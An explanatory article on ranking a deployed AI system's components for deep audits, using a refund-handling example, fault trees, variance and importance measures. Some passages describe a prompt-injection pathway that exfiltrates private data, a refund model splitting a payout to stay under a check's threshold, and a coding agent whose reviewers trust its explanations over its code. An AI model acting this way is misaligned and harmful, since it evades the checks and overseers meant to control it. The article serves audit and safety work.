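# Deciding which components of a deployed AI system to audit deeply, by their contribution to risk and uncertainty

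## Why the largest component is not always the one to audit

Organisations rarely deploy an AI model by itself. A language model that handles refund requests, for instance, may work alongside software that feeds it account records, an automated check that screens its proposals, and staff who review the proposals that pass. A tool connector may also let the model act directly in other systems, bypassing both the check and the staff. Any of these parts can fail and cause harm, but auditors seldom have the time or access to examine all of them closely. They can rank the parts by how much each adds to the expected harm from the system, or to uncertainty about that harm, instead of making the easy choice of auditing the largest part, which is usually the model.

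### The parts of a system and the price of a close look

A *component* is any part of the deployed system that an auditor can examine separately, including human procedures and services the operator buys from another company. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover more than the model. They found six kinds of element: data, model, output, user interaction, deployment setting and the wider ecosystem. They open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, and trace them largely to failures in how the parts worked together. Control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots weren't trained to counter its errors.

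Davis and colleagues cite an earlier count by Rismani and others in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Audits sometimes confuse the two. One audit reviewed by Davis and colleagues claimed to assess melanoma-classification systems but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a model's dangerous capabilities among the possible subjects for an internal auditor, but also lists access controls, logging, incident response and the decision to release a model.

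A *deep audit* is an intensive examination of one component, with privileged access and expert time, meant to narrow what is unknown about its failures. This could mean studying a model's internals and training records, or slipping cases with known answers into human reviewers' queue and sitting beside them while they work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" in a similar sense, to mean rigorous checking by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". However, it focuses on whole companies and warns against judging one component in isolation as if that settled the risk of the whole. The same warning applies to deep audits. Auditors have to use what they learn about a component to update an estimate for the entire system, or they will learn little about how safe the system is.

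Deep audits are expensive, and few people can do them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, each more expensive than the last, and consider the top two not yet feasible. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and they often share a single connection with a usage cap. One evaluation company, asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, found that doing so responsibly would mean buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

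Staffing also affects how many components a team can audit deeply. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one goes unaudited. If he is right, each additional kind of component requires another kind of expert, and a small team that tries to cover everything will produce many shallow audits.

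### Risk, and ignorance about risk

A component can deserve attention because it does a lot of harm, or because nobody knows how much harm it does. Distinguishing these reasons requires a little statistics.

The *variance* of an uncertain quantity is the average squared distance between its possible values and their mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which brings the figure back to the original units. Take two invented components, each with two equally likely rates of harmful events per million tasks:

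- Component A causes 2 or 4. The mean is 3, the variance is ((2 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²) / 2 = 1, and the standard deviation is 1.
- Component B causes 0 or 6. The mean is 3, the variance is ((0 − 3)² + (6 − 3)²) / 2 = 9, and the standard deviation is 3.

Components A and B have the same expected harm, three events per million tasks. But B might be harmless or cause twice that harm, while A's true rate is probably close to three. An audit that established the component's true rate would remove nine units of variance for B and one for A.

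Suppose the audit finds that B's rate is 6 events per million tasks. The next million tasks still may not produce exactly six. If the events occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The variance is then 6 and the standard deviation about 2.4, so a count of four or eight would be unremarkable. Auditing can't remove this chance variation, which statisticians call *aleatory* uncertainty. Ignorance of the rate itself is *epistemic* uncertainty, also called *reducible uncertainty* because evidence can remove it.

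Before the audit, a forecast of B's harmful events contains uncertainty from both chance and ignorance of the rate, and their variances add. Over the next million tasks, chance contributes 3 to the variance (the average of 0 and 6) and ignorance of the rate contributes 9. Over ten million tasks, chance contributes 30 and ignorance 900. So the more a system is used, the larger the share of uncertainty about its total harm that comes from not knowing the rates, which an audit can reduce.

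High risk and high uncertainty also call for different responses. If a component reliably causes five serious events per million tasks, its operator should repair it, restrict it or switch it off rather than pay experts to confirm that rate, although a deep audit might still help with the repair by revealing why the component fails. A component with a modest expected harm but a very wide range of plausible values is a better candidate for a deep audit, because the findings could change what the operator does.

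### What size does and does not indicate

People describe the size of a component in several ways, and the measures do not agree with each other.

| Measure | What it indicates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts in a model) | Roughly, a model's capacity and the cost of running it | How often its output does harm. A human reviewer or a tool connector has no comparable figure |
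| Lines of code | How many places a bug could hide, and how long a full reading would take | Consequences. One line that grants a permission can matter more than thousands that format text |
| Traffic | How many opportunities a component has to fail | How often it fails, how bad a failure is, and how well anyone knows either |
| Spending | What the organisation found important or difficult | Remaining ignorance, which may be lowest where the money went, if some of it paid for testing |

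Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" AI by its capabilities instead of computing power or research spending, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk. The same reasoning applies to choosing which components of a system to audit.

Traffic is the most defensible of the four, and ranking by it is sometimes sensible. For example, a company might run the same assistant, with the same checks and similar customers, in twelve countries, and have tested every installation equally well. If harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks, an installation with twice the traffic has twice the expected harm. It also has twice the standard deviation if the company is equally unsure about the failure rate everywhere. A more elaborate ranking would put the twelve installations in the same order and take more work. Traffic figures are also easy to get and hard to dispute, which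 helps when an audit has to start soon.

Size alone is a poor guide to which component to audit when failure rates, or knowledge of them, differ by large factors. Suppose that out of every million tasks, 900,000 go through a well-tested route and 100,000 through a new one. The old route causes either 0.9 or 1.1 harmful events per million tasks it handles, with equal probability. The new one causes either 0 or 18, also with equal probability. Multiplying by traffic, each route contributes an expected 0.9 events per million tasks of the whole system. The standard deviations are 0.09 for the old route and 0.9 for the new one, so the new route has a hundred times the variance with a ninth of the traffic. An auditor who went by volume would spend the budget on the old route, which is already well understood. Size still matters because traffic is a factor in each of these figures, and some rules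 for dividing an audit budget multiply size by spread for this reason.

### How financial auditors dealt with the same problem

Accountants have argued about this for years. A large corporate group may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and its auditor has to decide which ones to examine. For a long time the rules relied on the concept of a "significant component". The UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the older standard, *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised November 2019)*, treats a component as significant if it is of individual financial significance to the group, or if its particular nature or circumstances make significant risks of misstatement likely.

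The first test was size. Auditors could pick a benchmark such as assets, profit or turnover and treat every component above, for example, 15% of it as significant, on the reasoning that the risk of a material misstatement ordinarily rises with financial significance. These components got a full audit. The second test was for risky components that the size test would miss. The guidance in the FRC text gives the example of a unit that trades foreign currency, which can expose the whole group to a significant risk of misstatement while being financially unimportant itself. For components that met neither test, auditors ran analytical procedures at group level and looked more closely at a selection of them only if they would otherwise have had too little evidence.

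The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has since replaced this scheme. Under its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*, the auditor starts from the risks of material misstatement in the group's accounts as a whole, then works out where in the group to look. The standard applies to audits of group accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. *Auditing groups* (2025), guidance from the English and Welsh accountants' institute (ICAEW), describes ending the split between significant and non-significant components as one of the most fundamental changes in the standard's history.

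Not everyone liked the change. The accounting firm PwC, replying to the draft, pointed out that compulsory audits of the financially significant components had ensured enough rigorous work across the group. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022), a staff paper, records broad support for the principle along with several worries. Some respondents thought that a focus on significant components could still suit certain groups. Others feared that a central team working without local auditors would miss risks that arise inside a subsidiary, or that practice would vary widely between firms. Many small components can also add up to a large amount. The board kept size as a factor that may influence the auditor's judgement, but size no longer automatically triggers a full audit.

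These objections apply to AI systems almost unchanged. A ranking by risk depends on what the assessor knows about each part, and a size rule at least guards against an assessor who rationalizes skipping a large one. But the case for using size was stronger in accounting. A subsidiary's turnover and an error in its accounts are both sums of money, so turnover gives some indication of how large the error could be. Parameter counts and lines of code share no unit with harm. If size was too blunt to be the default in accounting, there seems little reason to make it the default for a system that combines a neural network, filters and human reviewers.

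### The December 2026 deadline

Choosing which components to audit has become a practical question. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitment adds a deadline to a voluntary accord of 29 September.

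Little is public about what these auditors will examine. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. This is broader than "model safety" and would include automated checks and perhaps human reviewers. But the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it specifies no single testing method and leaves standards and best practices to future meetings among the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. The auditors will therefore have to decide for themselves which components to examine first, or accept the company's suggestion.

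### Where the ranking method comes from

There is no standard procedure for ranking components. The ranking method combines statistical methods for dividing a variance among its causes, reliability engineering models of how failures combine, and the auditing practice of choosing where to look based on risk. Each has a long record in its own field, but the combination does not have a long record on deployed AI systems.

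Recent AI research has used parts of this approach. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) breaks complicated accident scenarios into steps that experts can estimate one at a time, a technique with a long history in other industries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) computes how much each of four risk factors adds to the uncertainty about total harm in nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyber misuse. All four contributed about equally. This is the right kind of calculation, but the factors describe misuse scenarios, not components an auditor could inspect.

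*Thumb on the scale* (2026) breaks down the variance in average scores from an evaluation in which an AI model grades written submissions. Differences between the submissions accounted for 29.7% of the variance, the grading method for 4.2% and the software around the judging model for 0.8%, which left 65.3% unexplained. The joint effect of method and software came out at 0.0%, although the individual rulings showed a clear one, because averaging the scores hid it. Anyone dividing up the risk of a whole system could make the same mistake.

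*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes splitting the risk of a whole deployed system into contributions from datasets, hardware and models, and updating these continually from the system's observed behaviour. It illustrates the proposal with an example. The split is meant as a working allocation for diagnosis and budgeting, and the paper does not claim that the three parts are causally independent or that behaviour alone can uniquely identify each part's effect. The basic version omits human oversight and external tools, though the framework allows them to be added as extra terms. For the refund system, an auditor would have to add the reviewers and the connector before the split could show whether either deserves a deep audit.

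## Listing the components and writing the system's risk as a formula

To rank components by risk, an auditor needs a formula that connects all of them to one kind of harm. The auditor chooses the harm and a unit for measuring it, sets the system's boundary, lists the components inside it, traces how the harm could arise through them, and estimates how often each one fails. The mathematics is fairly easy. The serious mistakes tend to come early, when the auditor measures the wrong harm or leaves a component off the list, and careful arithmetic can't correct them.

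### The harm, the boundary and the list

Engineers call the outcome they are analysing the *top event*. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), reports a surprising number of cases in which analysts defined the top event wrongly because they never checked with the people who would use the result. For a crewed launch, the top event could be loss of the vehicle, of the crew or of the mission, and the analysis would probably differ for each.

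The refund system has the same problem. It could pay someone who is owed nothing, refuse a valid claim, or show a customer's records to a stranger. A stricter automated check might reduce wrongful payments but increase wrongful refusals, so whether it appears to reduce risk depends on the definition of harm. A simple solution is to set a severity threshold, count each event above it as one serious harmful event, and ignore the rest. This is crude because it treats all events above the threshold as equally bad. If some components cause much worse events than others, the auditor should write a separate formula for each class of severity.

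A count of events also needs a denominator. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends fixing a time interval, typically a year. Traffic through an AI system can double in a few months, so a rate per task is steadier. The operator can multiply that rate by the number of tasks per year to get an annual figure. In the example used in the following sections, *system risk* (R) is the number of serious harmful events per million tasks.

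The boundary separates what the auditor will analyse from what they will take for granted. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise writing down the assumed state of anything on the boundary, such as a power supply. If the auditor of the refund system leaves out the customer database, they should state that they assume the account records are correct, so that others can challenge that assumption.

How finely to divide the system depends partly on the data. Stamatelatos and colleagues stop at the level with the best failure data, but divide further when a decision concerns a smaller part or when two parts share something, such as a power source. For planning audits, it also makes sense to stop at the smallest part an auditor could examine separately. This choice matters because splitting a component can change its place in the ranking.

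The list should include components that rarely run. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare. If the refund system's emergency stop broke, the failure would be hidden. An inventory compiled from activity logs would probably omit the stop, and nobody would learn that it was broken until they needed it.

### Tracing the paths with a fault tree

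A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces the top event back to its causes. At each step the analyst lists only the immediate causes, which makes it harder to miss one. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. A burst main in the street would appear at a later step, as a possible reason that no water is reaching the tap.

The diagram joins causes with OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur. In the refund system, a serious harmful event can come through the reviewed route OR through the tool connector, which bypasses review. On the reviewed route, the model must propose something harmful AND the automated check must miss it AND the human reviewer must miss it.

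Even without numbers, engineers can use the tree to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The refund system has two. One consists of a harmful proposal and two misses, and the other consists only of harm through the connector, which no other component guards against.

To calculate the probability of an AND gate, where A and B must both happen, the analyst multiplies the probability of A by the probability of B *given that A has happened*. The analyst can use B's ordinary probability only if the two are independent. Suppose the check misses 10% of harmful proposals, and the reviewer misses 20% of harmful proposals in general. If the misses are independent, 2% get past both. But the harmful proposals that the check misses may also be harder for people to catch. If the reviewer misses 60% of those, 6% get past both. The analyst therefore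 needs the reviewer's miss rate for the harmful proposals that the check let through.

For an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap. The course chapter *Probability Tools and Techniques* (2009) explains that simple addition double-counts the cases where both events occur. With independent probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, the answer is 0.28 instead of 0.30. For rare events, the analyst can just add, because the overlap is negligible. If two independent events have probabilities of 4 and 1 in a million, the overlap is 4 in a trillion.

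The refund system's tree then becomes a short formula:

**R = P × F × H + D**

P is the number of harmful proposals the model makes per million tasks. F is the fraction of these that the automated check misses, and H is the fraction of those that the human reviewer also misses. D is the number of serious harmful events per million tasks that come through the connector. In the running example, which is invented, the average estimates are 200 for P, 0.10 for F, 0.20 for H and 1 for D. The check lets through 20 of the 200 harmful proposals, and the reviewer lets through 4 of those. The connector adds 1, so the expected value of R is 5.

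### A distribution for each rate

These averages don't show how little anyone may know about the rates used to calculate them. The auditor therefore gives each rate a *probability distribution*, which describes the values it might have and how plausible each is.

Stamatelatos and colleagues rank evidence from most to least trustworthy, starting with data from actual missions with the same component, then mission data on a similar design, then various kinds of tests, and finally standard reliability handbooks. For the refund system, the equivalent order might be incident records from this deployment, records from a similar one, tests on replayed customer requests, and public benchmarks.

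They also warn that a mismatch between the source of the data and the actual use can cause much more uncertainty than a small sample does. If a company tests its check on 10,000 artificial fraud attempts, the sampling error will be tiny, but real fraudsters may behave differently, so the distribution for F should be wide enough to allow for that.

Suitable data on human error are often missing, so analysts turn to expert opinion. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a way to save effort, in which the analyst first assigns a pessimistic error rate and estimates it more accurately only if it makes a large difference to the probability of the top event.

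Risk analysts often use a *lognormal* distribution for a failure rate, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. A lognormal rate can't be negative, and its distribution has a long tail of high values. The NASA manual reproduces part of a Space Shuttle data table with an entry for leakage from a burst disk, a pressure-relief part. The entry records no failures and no exposure, yet it gives a median of 6.58 leaks per million hours and an "error factor" of 15. This usually means that the rate has a 5% chance of being more than 15 times the median (about 99 leaks per million hours) and a 5% chance of being less than a fifteenth of it (about 0.4). The long tail pulls the mean up to 25.5, almost four times the median.

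An auditor can get a lognormal distribution from an expert with two questions. What is your middle estimate, which the true rate is as likely to exceed as not? And what value would it exceed only one time in twenty? Suppose an engineer answers 0.45 and 3.6 harmful events per million tasks for the connector:

- The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(3.6 / 0.45) / 1.645, or about 1.26.
- The mean is 0.45 × exp(σ² / 2), or about 1.0.
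- The squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is exp(σ²) − 1, or about 3.9.

The squared ratio measures how uncertain a rate is relative to its own average, so it allows comparisons between rates in different units. The engineer's answers nearly reproduce the running example's figures for D. The full set is:

| Component | Mean | Squared ratio of standard deviation to mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of the distribution | Share of the system by size |
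|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 200 per million | 0.25 | 100 | 82 to 389 | 90% |
| F, automated check | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.018 to 0.28 | 5% |
| H, human reviewer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 to 0.47 | 2% |
| D, tool connector | 1 per million | 4 | 2 | 0.056 to 3.6 | 3% |

The size shares are also assumed. The model is by far the largest of the four components, and its failure rate has the smallest relative uncertainty. The connector makes up 3% of the system, and its failure rate could plausibly be almost zero or several times the average estimate.

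All four distributions are lognormal. They are also independent, so the auditor can multiply the means of P, F and H to get the mean of their product. Putting the four medians into the formula instead gives about 2.5, half the true expected value. An auditor who asks experts for "typical" rates and multiplies the answers will make this mistake.

The lognormal is only an approximation for F and H. Both are fractions, so they can't exceed 1, but the lognormal gives F about a 1 in 1,400 chance of doing so and H about a 1 in 450 chance. A distribution limited to values between 0 and 1 would be more correct. The lognormal keeps the arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand, and the error here is small.

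### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* breaks a possible accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, somebody calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back early in the Apollo programme, and the answer was so low that it discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

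*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* applies the method to general-purpose AI, which has little failure history to draw on. To find hazards, assessors work through a taxonomy with four headings: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as access to the internet or other software), and the areas of life where harm could occur. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same.

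Assessors look for harm from competence as well as from error. A refund model could lose money by misreading a receipt or by being extremely good at finding ways to close a complaint. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of items for dangers that neither has alone.

For each hazard, the assessors write out a pathway, working either forwards from a property of the system or backwards from a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document in the files that a model consults. The system takes it in, the model retrieves it during a routine query, and the hidden instructions lead the model to send private data to an outsider. Assessors estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, so they don't have to assume that the steps are independent. They can use test results to estimate the probability of a single step. If testers got past a safety filter in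 30% of attempts, assessors treat that as partial evidence and consider how closely the test resembled the pathway.

To handle uncertainty, the framework uses six broad bands for severity and nine for likelihood instead of exact figures. The lowest likelihood band covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions. When they work in a team, they first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The final result uses the highest estimates that remain after the discussion.

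Taking the highest estimate makes sense for deciding whether to release a system, where underestimating the risk is the worse mistake. It is less suitable for choosing what to audit. A component with a well-established high rate and one with a low but disputed rate could get the same score, although only the second needs an audit to establish its rate. An auditor who borrows this procedure should keep all the estimates, because disagreement between them is evidence of uncertainty. The likelihood bands are also coarse for this purpose. The top one covers a factor of ten, while the middle 90% of the distribution for F covers a factor of about 15.

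Assessors must still judge when they have looked at enough hazards under a heading, how likely an unprecedented event is, and how a technical failure would spread through society. The paper acknowledges that the resulting figures may not be perfectly reproducible and that assessors with bad incentives could seriously degrade them. The framework's project site, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, adds that the ready-made categories could narrow assessors' thinking and that evaluations may quickly go out of date. The accompanying workbook was an alpha version in initial user testing when the paper described it. For now, the framework is more useful for finding pathways and documenting guesses than for producing reliable numbers.

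### Accidents in which no part fails

Some safety engineers think that a list of component failures is the wrong place to start. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, argued that methods built around failure events have trouble with software errors, complex human decisions and organisational causes. This line of thought led to an alternative method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

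*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the problem with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft used descent engines to slow down, and its software was supposed to switch them off as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs caused false signals from these sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software started reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), although every component had performed as designed.

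STPA looks for such cases by asking who or what controls each process. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each of these failures could happen.

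In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI and point out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. This could easily happen in the refund system. Suppose the check correctly passes any refund under $100, and the model settles a $1,140 complaint with twelve refunds of $95. The check follows its rule each time, and the reviewer, who sees the refunds one by one among hundreds of others, has no reason to object.

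In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imagined but realistic coding agent inside a frontier AI company. They decided against fault trees because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They found several ways to lose control without a broken component. A correct command to stop the agent could arrive after the damage is done. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. A single policy function sets the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds, so if it becomes lax, all of these safeguards weaken together.

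Leveson and Thomas also object to the probabilities themselves, arguing that calculating the chance of a failure assumes failures are random, which isn't true of software or people. For example, a filter given the same input will make the same mistake every time. But F is the fraction of harmful proposals that the filter misses in a given stream of tasks, and that fraction exists even if the filter is perfectly predictable. The objection is stronger when someone is trying to defeat the filter. A fraudster who discovers what it misses will send more of the same, so an F estimated from last month's traffic will be too low.

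Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods of hazard analysis, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they advocate the method, and their handbook omits most references. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. This result is encouraging, but the study concerned the reliability of an online service, not harm from an AI system.

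A fault tree can include events in which no part broke, though the objection is right about how people often use fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a *fault*, which includes a component doing the right thing at the wrong time. Their example is a drawbridge that opens because its operator gave the command too early. This event belongs in the tree even though the bridge worked. Likewise, an analyst could have drawn the lander's accident as an AND gate joining a false signal from the legs and software that was already monitoring for that signal.

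The refund formula can include such hazards in the same way. The auditor could add a term I for harm from split refunds, so that R = P × F × H + D + I, and give I a wide distribution if nobody has studied it. A policy that governs both the check and the reviewers can be listed and audited as a separate component, although F and H would then no longer be independent. The running example leaves out both split refunds and the shared policy.

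STPA doesn't produce a ranking. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they lacked data on frequency and consequences, and they offer the list as candidates for someone with inside access to prioritise. They also expect that other analysts would produce a different list from the same sources. It makes sense to extend the list with STPA or a similar method first, and then use the formula to compare the hazards.

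A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst considered realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge, so a formula derived from the tree omits any others too. An auditor could add a catch-all term for unlisted hazards, which might make the estimate of R more complete. But the formula still couldn't rank those hazards or show which component to examine.

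## Each component's share of the expected harm

The refund system is expected to cause 5 serious events per million tasks, and an auditor can calculate how much each component contributes to that figure. Reliability engineers do this with *importance measures*, many of which they developed or refined for nuclear plants. Rausand warns in *Component Importance* that the literature doesn't always define these measures consistently, so anyone who quotes one should also give its formula.

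### Four importance measures

In the table, R₀ is the value R would have if the component never failed, and R₁ is the value if it always failed. All other rates stay at their means.

| Measure | Formula | Question | P | F | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's measure | Slope of R as the component's rate changes | How much does R rise per unit increase in this rate? | 0.02 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
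| Fussell-Vesely importance | (R − R₀) / R | What fraction of the harm runs through this component? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R₀ | By what factor would R fall if the component were perfect? | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Risk achievement worth | R₁ / R | By what factor would R rise if the component always failed? | – | 8.2 | 4.2 | – |

Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed the first measure in 1969. For the automated check, the slope is P × H = 200 × 0.20 = 40, so if its miss rate rose from 10% to 11%, R would rise by 0.4. Comparing the slopes for P and F is meaningless because they have different units, but the slopes for F and H can be compared because F and H are both fractions.

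The check has twice the reviewer's slope even though it misses fewer harmful proposals. This is normal for safeguards that back each other up. In Rausand's example of two components in parallel, the system works as long as either one does, and the more reliable component has the higher Birnbaum importance because its failure would leave only the weaker one. The slope for F also doesn't depend on F, so a check that missed 1% of harmful proposals instead of 10% would still score 40. Haugen and Rausand say in *Importance of Basic Events* that this may be regarded as a weakness of the measure.

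Fussell-Vesely importance, the *share of risk*, is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. The cut set of P, F and H accounts for 4 of the 5 expected events, so all three have an importance of 0.8. The formula in the table gives the same answer for this system. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, define the measure slightly differently, as the probability that the component had failed given that the system failed. Their definition also counts a component that happened to be broken during an unrelated accident, so anyone calculating the measure from incident logs should decide which definition to use.

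Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding which parts most need maintenance to keep them reliable. Risk reduction worth ranks components in the same order as Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), because it equals 1 / (1 − FV), as Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) note in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. For example, an FV of 0.8 always gives a risk reduction worth of 5.

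Risk achievement worth does add information about the check and the reviewer. With the check switched off, F is 1 and R is 200 × 1 × 0.20 + 1 = 41, which is 8.2 times its present value. Without the reviewer, R is 21, or 4.2 times its present value. The measure works poorly for P and D, which are sources of harm and have no natural "failed" state. If the model proposed something harmful on every task, the ratio would be about 4,000, but nobody would keep running such a system.

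### Why components on the same path tie

The model, the check and the reviewer have equal shares because making any one of them perfect would block the whole path. Their shares do not depend on how well anyone understands them. P and F both have a share of 0.8, even though the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.25 for P and 1 for F.

The four shares add up to 2.6, or 260%, so they can't directly serve as percentages of an audit budget. An auditor could divide each by 2.6, which would give about 31% to each component on the path and 8% to the connector. But if the auditor then listed the check as two successive filters, each filter would score 0.8, the total would be 3.4, and the connector's portion would fall to 6% even though the system hadn't changed.

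Other measures give equal scores to different components. Borgonovo and Smith analyse a system with two redundant lines, each containing a pump and a valve. The pumps fail more often, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for each valve. All four parts have the same risk achievement worth, 8.84, because a line stops working if either its pump or its valve fails.

### How nuclear plants sort their equipment

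US nuclear regulation traditionally divides equipment into "safety-related" and "nonsafety-related", based on a fixed set of accidents that a plant must withstand. Risk assessments later revealed that some safety-related equipment has little effect on safety, while some equipment outside the category matters a great deal. A rule adopted in 2004, 10 CFR 50.69, lets plant operators take this into account. The rule is voluntary, and its text, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, sets out four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

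| | Significant for safety | Low significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1: keeps its special requirements | RISC-3: loses many special requirements but must still work |
| **Nonsafety-related** | RISC-2: the operator must ensure that it performs as the risk assessment assumes | RISC-4: gets no alternative requirements |

The usual method for sorting equipment comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry document. A component becomes a candidate for the significant classes if it exceeds any one of these thresholds:

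- a total Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005 across all its failure modes
- a risk achievement worth of 2 for any single failure mode
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a *common-cause* failure, in which several parts fail together for the same reason.

The guideline gives the example of a valve with six failure modes. None has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but their importances total 0.01082, so the valve qualifies. Its individual risk achievement worth is only 1.7, but the common-cause failure of all three valves in its group has a risk achievement worth of 54, which would have qualified the valve by itself.

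These thresholds are far too low to separate the components of the refund system. Even the connector's share of 0.2 is forty times the first threshold. The thresholds make more sense for a nuclear plant, because it has a huge number of parts and the aim is to find those that can safely receive less attention.

Under a relative measure, a deliberately pessimistic estimate for one contributor makes the others look less important than they are. When a pessimistic estimate of internal flooding has this effect, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommends calculating importance a second time with flooding left out. In the refund system, if a cautious auditor entered 45 for D instead of 1, the reviewed path's share would fall from 80% to about 8%.

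Analysts must also test whether their assumptions hide an important component. For example, they set all human error rates to their 95th percentiles, the values with a 5% chance of being exceeded, and recalculate. An auditor could test the refund system similarly by raising one rate at a time to its 95th percentile and leaving the others at their means. R would be about 12.2 for F, 10.4 for H, 8.8 for P and 7.6 for D. This breaks the tie because the calculation uses the width of each distribution. But it tests only one bad value per component and doesn't show what happens when several rates are high together.

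A component that scores below the thresholds must also pass a check on the plant's layers of defence and a review by an expert panel, which can move it up to a significant class. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives reasons for such caution. A group of components can matter even if no single member does, and an incomplete risk assessment distorts every score. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. The committee reported that some applications required both a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2, unless one of the two was much higher. Nobody knew how these choices related to the actual frequency of reactor damage.

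The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the industry method in a guide it issued for trial use in 2006. The NRC still lists that version, and its June 2025 review identified issues for future consideration.

### Contributions that add up to the total

Banks have a related problem when they divide a portfolio's risk among its assets, and they usually want the contributions to add up to the total. A common solution is *Euler allocation*, which *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) explains in detail. The method requires that the assets' losses add up to the portfolio's loss, and that doubling every loss doubles the measured risk.

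To find a part's contribution to the total risk, the analyst increases that part's losses by a tiny percentage and divides the resulting rise in total risk by that percentage. If R is the sum of the parts Xᵢ and ρ is the risk measure, part i's contribution is the derivative of ρ(R + hXᵢ) with respect to h at h = 0. These contributions sum to ρ(R) by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions.

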